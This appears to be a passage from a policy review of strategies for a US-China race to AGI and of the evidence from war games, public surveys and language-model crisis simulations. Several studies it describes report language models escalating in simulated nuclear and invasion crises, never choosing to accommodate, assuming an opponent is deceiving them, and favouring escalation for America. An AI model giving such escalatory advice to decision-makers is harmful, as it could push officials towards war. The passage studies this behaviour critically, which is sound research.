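Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose to prepare for such a breakthrough without trying to win the race or slow it down. They think the danger comes largely from the expectation that the first country with AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, America would make its AI industry harder to disable and would develop ways to counter new weapons that a rival built with AI. In the attack test, the first measure lowers a rival's estimate of *s*, and the second lowers America's own estimate of *L* because a Chinese lead would do less harm.

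The Rideout strategy doesn't require anyone to settle whether a decisive lead is possible. It is modelled on the Cold War protection of nuclear forces, which made a surprise attack less attractive because the victim could still retaliate. The comparison is imperfect, since a data centre that survives an attack cannot retaliate by itself. Protection would also cost money and might slow AI companies down, so they would need persuading. Rideout would fail if AGI did allow its owner to defeat every countermeasure, which is when America would need it most.

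Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, also relies on protection. He would add formal promises by America and China not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence, and enough investment to keep either country from falling far behind. He admits there is too little trust for the promises to work on their own.

Officials who followed these strategies would interpret a rival's defences differently from officials who followed MAIM. Suppose China fortified its largest data centres and moved some of its computers to secret locations. Frelinger and Mueller's approach suggests that this could make war less likely by making an American attack harder. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. If a rival did so anyway, and ignored warnings and offers to negotiate, they would treat this as ample confirmation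 of its "belligerent intentions". But a government would also protect its computers if it were frightened, especially if somebody had already started to sabotage them.

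## What experiments, war games and simulations show

Researchers could test whether an official sees a fortified data centre as a sign of fear or of ambition. They could tell one group of officials that China is frightened and another that it is racing, then compare what the two groups recommend. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on people who make AI policy. Some studies put officials or security specialists in a simulated crisis without varying what they believe about the rival. Others vary the message but test it on the public, and several use language models in place of people.

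### Officials and simulated cabinets

The most senior players took part in three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members facing a cyber crisis. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the government had backed.

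Because the attackers were criminals, the exercises provide no evidence about how these officials see China or any other state. They do show that researchers can bring busy senior people together. If the culprit were a Chinese company in half of the sessions, the exercise would become an experiment on images of a rival. It would need many more than three sessions, because officials in the same session influence one another, so each session counts as roughly one observation.

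Surveys can reach more officials, but they have covered other topics. In a survey of 690 American local officials, published in 2021, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that those who said they knew more about AI were more willing to approve uses of it, including military surveillance. The survey was about adopting AI at home, and local officials don't decide on chip controls.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which players advise the American president, address this report's question more directly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. That is about 25 times the size of the national AI fund that China set up in January 2025. In the second turn, a leading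 American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support.

Players' recommendations depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought it would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required Washington to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

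In RAND's formal model of the race, an official who thinks AGI is more dangerous similarly has less reason to accelerate, whatever they think of China. The exercise offers some evidence from human players for this prediction, which had rested only on mathematics. But Predd and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, so a player who already wanted to be tough on China might have argued for a first-mover advantage to justify it. Their findings are also qualitative, so they don't show how much the beliefs mattered.

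The scenario told players that Beijing had decided on a crash programme, so they did not have to work out whether China was racing or just a fast follower, a question that divides real officials. They still questioned whether the programme could succeed in a year and whether the American company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Many also suggested helping American laboratories with capital investment and looser energy rules, both fairly mild forms of escalation.

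In another exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the president's most senior security advisers, and responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, the agents controlled robots and drones, as well as water and power supplies. The players thought it essential to establish who or what was behind the attack in order to shape the international response. This fits the earlier argument that pictures of war matter most before anyone knows the facts, but the exercise did not compare players who held different pictures.

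### War games with security specialists

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues ran the same war game, about a fictional crisis between America and China, with language models and with 214 national security experts playing in teams. The models and the experts agreed on many of the broad choices but differed considerably on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Changing details of the scenario also significantly affected the models' answers.

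Later accounts have made the result sound stronger. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) writes that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. But Lamparth and colleagues wrote that models *can* be more aggressive, and that the differences depended on which model they used and whether it first wrote out an imaginary discussion among the players. Their main comparison is between experts and models, so the study is less useful for explaining why some teams of experts escalated further than others.

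An older war game is more informative on that point, although it was about nuclear and cyber weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players manage a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. Some groups had a secret way to hack and disable the rival's nuclear command systems, and some learned that their own might be vulnerable. Overconfidence in their own hacking encouraged players to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. This was a greater danger than fear of being hacked, which did not push players towards using nuclear weapons first.

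In the attack test from the previous section, those players had raised *s*, the chance that an attack works. If officials behave the same way, confidence that sabotage would stop a Chinese AGI project could be as dangerous as fear of the project itself. But a data centre is a very different target from a nuclear command system, and an official might expect a milder response to sabotaging a data centre.

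### Losing the race in Intelligence Rising

The largest record of people role-playing an AI race comes from Intelligence Rising, a game developed mainly by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team divides its research effort among AI projects and takes up to two other actions, such as passing a law, hacking a rival or offering a treaty. Teams choose at the same time and can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI. A final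 roll decides whether a team's system is safe.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The attacker was usually a government, American or Chinese, working with one of its companies. In one example, China and Tencent discovered that Alphabet was pursuing the most advanced AI and launched a joint cyber operation to halt the project or put themselves in a position to steal it. Some games escalated to troop deployments and autonomous weapons, and a few to nuclear weapons, but military conflict never improved a game's outcome. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to take over its chip factories, which slowed American companies but didn't stop them.

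The facilitators explain these attacks much as James Fearon explains preventive war. They came to think it was critical to have a treaty protecting other states' independence after the most advanced AI arrives. But they recognise that making the treaty binding would take more cooperation on secret technology than any two rivals have ever managed.

The players seldom agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one team with a lot of AI resources usually cheated. No team ever delayed its final system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew a good deal about the risks. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people worry about AI or work on it. This knowledge was not enough to make them hold back, at least in a game where no lives were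 at stake.

Armed forces proved less destabilising than cyber power. The facilitators suggest this is because states build armies in public but can build cyber weapons in secret. This is some evidence for openness, but in several of the mathematical race models, knowing a rival's capability can make matters worse.

The rules probably encouraged some of the aggression. Military and cyber strength counted towards victory, so players had a reason to build them up. The game also had a last turn, after which nobody could punish cheating, whereas real governments have to keep dealing with one another. After a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team in private whether it wanted to defect, which may have given some teams the idea. The designers also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, to show players how fast it might move, but actual progress turned out closer to the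 game's pace than they had expected.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of the weaknesses in their method. The evidence comes from three facilitators, who helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games and relied more on memory for the rest. They regularly compared notes, so their impressions were not independent. The phrase "quite a few" is therefore too vague to yield a probability that a losing state will attack.

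Most of the players were not officials either. The groups included AI companies, think tanks, insurance companies, university courses and student societies. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. The paper has no category for government departments, though it classes three groups as "other".

### How Western players imagined China

The game may be better evidence of how Westerners picture China than of what China would do. Of the 35 games played in person, 21 were in Britain, seven were in the United States, and none was in China. The facilitators found that their mainly American and European players were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The facilitators were also unsure whether confident players portrayed their roles more accurately.

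Players acting as the Chinese government and those acting as Tencent or Baidu tended to behave as one team. They spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although nobody had told them to and the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. Players acting as American companies, by contrast, often deceived their own government. The Chinese teams' behaviour matches the image of a state-directed China, and it fits the tendency Jervis described to see rivals as more centralised than they are.

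The game's rules reinforced this image. To nationalise a company, the American government had to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or a court challenge. The game treated full nationalisation as acceptable in China. The facilitators then observed that China found coordination easier, but the rules had partly built in that conclusion.

However, the players usually portrayed China's government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and often as more predictable. Over the years, the facilitators also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected Western states' independence. These results suggest that people can believe in a united, state-directed Chinese programme without holding a bad-faith model of it.

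### The arms-race message and the public

The clearest experiment on the race framing used the American public, and it is now eight years old. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). All of them first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

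- America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race carried the same risk, and people should use AI for the good of everybody, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both, and many saw no contradiction between them.

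Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe calculated that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article changed little. One reason may be that even the control group had just read about an arms race, so the experiment had no comparison group that hadn't heard the race framing. The articles also quoted different speakers, and some respondents may have trusted Musk more than an official.

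The result is still evidence against the idea that talk of a race automatically makes people want to race, because the most effective article described the race itself as the danger. American opinion may have changed since 2018, when few people had used a chatbot and the US government had not yet restricted China's access to AI chips.

In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz found a stronger effect from a rival's conduct. Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them. A general warning about falling behind may therefore persuade people less than news that somebody else is building a particular weapon.

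*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which measured opinions without trying to change them. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much control a human kept. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country.

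People who thought AI was beneficial were the most likely to support its military use, followed by people with hawkish views on foreign policy. Jungherr and colleagues had expected those who saw AI as risky to be less supportive, but they were more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may see military AI as dangerous but necessary for their country. If that is right, warning people about AI could increase their support for an arms build-up. The finding seems to conflict with Zhang and Dafoe's, but the 2026 survey asked about the risks of AI in general, while the Musk article warned about the risks of an arms race.

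The survey's closest measure of an image of a rival was trust in the major powers. Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, as image theory would predict. In Britain and America, people who trusted the United States were also more supportive. These correlations can't show that distrust causes support, because people who already favour a strong army may come to distrust Russia for the same reasons. Chinese respondents may also have been guarded on military questions, as they are when asked about the Communist Party.

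Kertzer's comparison of elites with the public, described earlier, gives some reason to think that results like these carry over to officials.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Language models are cheap to study and can run without breaks, so researchers have simulated far more crises with them than with human players. Payne had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

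In Payne's games, threats provoked escalation more often than they produced compliance, and conflict accelerated when both sides were highly credible. Every game ended with a winner and a loser. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Human leaders did better in the Cuban missile crisis, when Khrushchev withdrew his missiles and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

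Deadlines seem to have made a large difference. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as shifting under deadline pressure from apparent passivity to a calculated willingness to use strategic nuclear weapons. Similarly, some argue that leaders who expect a rival to reach AGI soon will take more risks. But judging by the win rates, GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games and eight with deadlines. The scenarios also differed between games, so the deadline may not explain all of the change.

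The study also includes a small example of an AI applying the bad-faith model to its opponent. When the opponent's actions did not match its signals, the AI wrote that this suggested "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control—we should assume the former". The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident, and told only the side that had chosen the action. A side that always assumed deception would have mistaken such an accident for an attack.

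*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) used a simpler design, which makes it easier to see what changed the answers. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rated its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100 in five scenarios. Chupilkin varied seven facts within each scenario: the chance of victory, support at home, foreign condemnation, military deaths, civilian deaths, economic damage, and whether the opportunity to attack was about to disappear. Each fact had two possible values, which gave 128 versions of each scenario, or 640 in total. The model answered each version 100 times.

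The average score was about 35. High support at home raised it by 26 points and a high chance of victory by 23. Each cost of war lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points, with civilian deaths lowering it least. A closing window of opportunity had a significant effect in only two of the five scenarios. That seems to conflict with Payne's result, although a sentence about a closing window is much weaker than a deadline that ends the game.

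Two of Chupilkin's scenarios resemble opposite sides of a war over Taiwan. The model plays the leader of a great power that claims a self-governing island as its province, or of an ally that the island has asked for help. Its average willingness to fight was 30 for taking the island and 43 for defending it, so a planner using the model for advice would get a more warlike answer in Washington than in Beijing. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues found a bias in the same direction when they tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios in a study published in 2025. The models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for America and Britain.

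### Why language models cannot stand in for policymakers

The choice of model can matter more than any fact about the crisis. GPT-4o gave an average score of only 2, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave 39. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from OpenAI, was wider than the effect of any fact that Chupilkin varied. Asking one model the same question 100 times measures how consistent that model is. It does not show how 100 officials would differ because of their careers, convictions and memories.

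Models also learn from books that contain the theories researchers want to test. Payne finds that the models' behavior supports the theories of Jervis, Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, but the models may have learned that behavior from the writings of these theorists and their followers. If so, a simulated spiral shows that a model can imitate a scholar's account of one. Unlike policymakers, models also don't answer to voters or colleagues or risk losing anyone in a war.

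Lamparth and colleagues found that telling language models the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did. This is an even more serious problem for using language models to study beliefs, because a model that responds the same way for a pacifist and a sociopath is unlikely to show how an official who thinks like a realist differs from one who worries about accidents.

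Payne accepts that simulations are useful only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning. Simulations may also matter because armed forces already use chatbots to analyse intelligence, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed. A model that always advises escalation would be dangerous even if no human thinks that way. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) that all five models they tested escalated in hard-to-predict ways and tended to start arms races.

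### No direct test of the three pictures of war

None of these studies directly varied the folk, realpolitik and systems-theoretic pictures, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Chupilkin links the seven facts to different theories of international relations, such as the chance of victory to realism, but those facts describe a war rather than the decision-maker's beliefs about war.

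Zhang and Dafoe unintentionally came closer. In their nationalist article, the danger was falling behind China, while in the article quoting Musk it was the arms race, which is close to the systems-theoretic picture. The article quoting Musk reduced support for military investment. This is a single result from the public, and the articles did not explain how wars start.

Payne's accidents suggest a design for a proper test. Researchers could give each human player one of three short accounts of how a past war began, attributing it to an aggressor, a failed bargain or a chain of errors. The rival's AI agents would then do something hostile and unexplained, and the researchers would record whether the player retaliated, bargained or called the other side. They would also need to check whether the account had changed the player's beliefs, since a short text may not change a belief that an official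 has held for decades.

The table lists the evidence roughly by how close each study comes to testing real officials. It includes two earlier experiments, one on hostile images and one on perspective-taking, because they tested beliefs about a rival more directly than most of the AI studies did.

| Framing or belief | Study | Population | Response | Strength as evidence about officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
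| AGI gives its first owner an advantage | Predd and colleagues | Players advising a simulated American president, six runs | A more aggressive response that bypasses normal procedures | Weak to moderate: a realistic task, but no random assignment |
| "Our cyberattack will work" | Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer | 580 war-game players | More aggressive attacks on nuclear forces | Moderate, but not about AI |
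| The rival is about to win the AI race | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Mostly AI specialists and students, 43 games | The losing side sometimes attacks | Weak: facilitators' recollections, and rules that reward power |
| The rival has a hostile history | *Images and policy preferences* | Subjects in a simulated conflict | More confrontational policies | Weak to moderate: shows cause, but not about AI or officials |
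| The arms race could cause a catastrophic war | Zhang and Dafoe | 2,000 American adults | Less support for military investment | Weak to moderate: random assignment, but old |
| America must stay ahead of China | Zhang and Dafoe | The same adults | Little change | Weak: everybody had already read about an arms race |
| Others are building autonomous weapons | Horowitz | American adults | More support for developing them | Weak to moderate, and limited to one kind of weapon |
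| Seeing the dispute as the rival does | Kertzer, Brutger and Quek | Chinese and American adults | Often a shift towards escalation | Weak to moderate: shows cause, but not about AI |
| Hawkish views; in Europe, distrust of Russia | Jungherr and colleagues | 9,000 people in nine countries | More support for military AI | Weak: a large survey, but only correlations |
| Time is running out | Payne | Three language models, 21 games | One model became far more aggressive | None: evidence about models |
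| Victory is likely and voters approve | Chupilkin | Mainly one language model, 640 scenario versions | Greater willingness to invade | None: evidence about models |
| Folk, realpolitik or systems-theoretic picture | No known study | None | Unknown | None |
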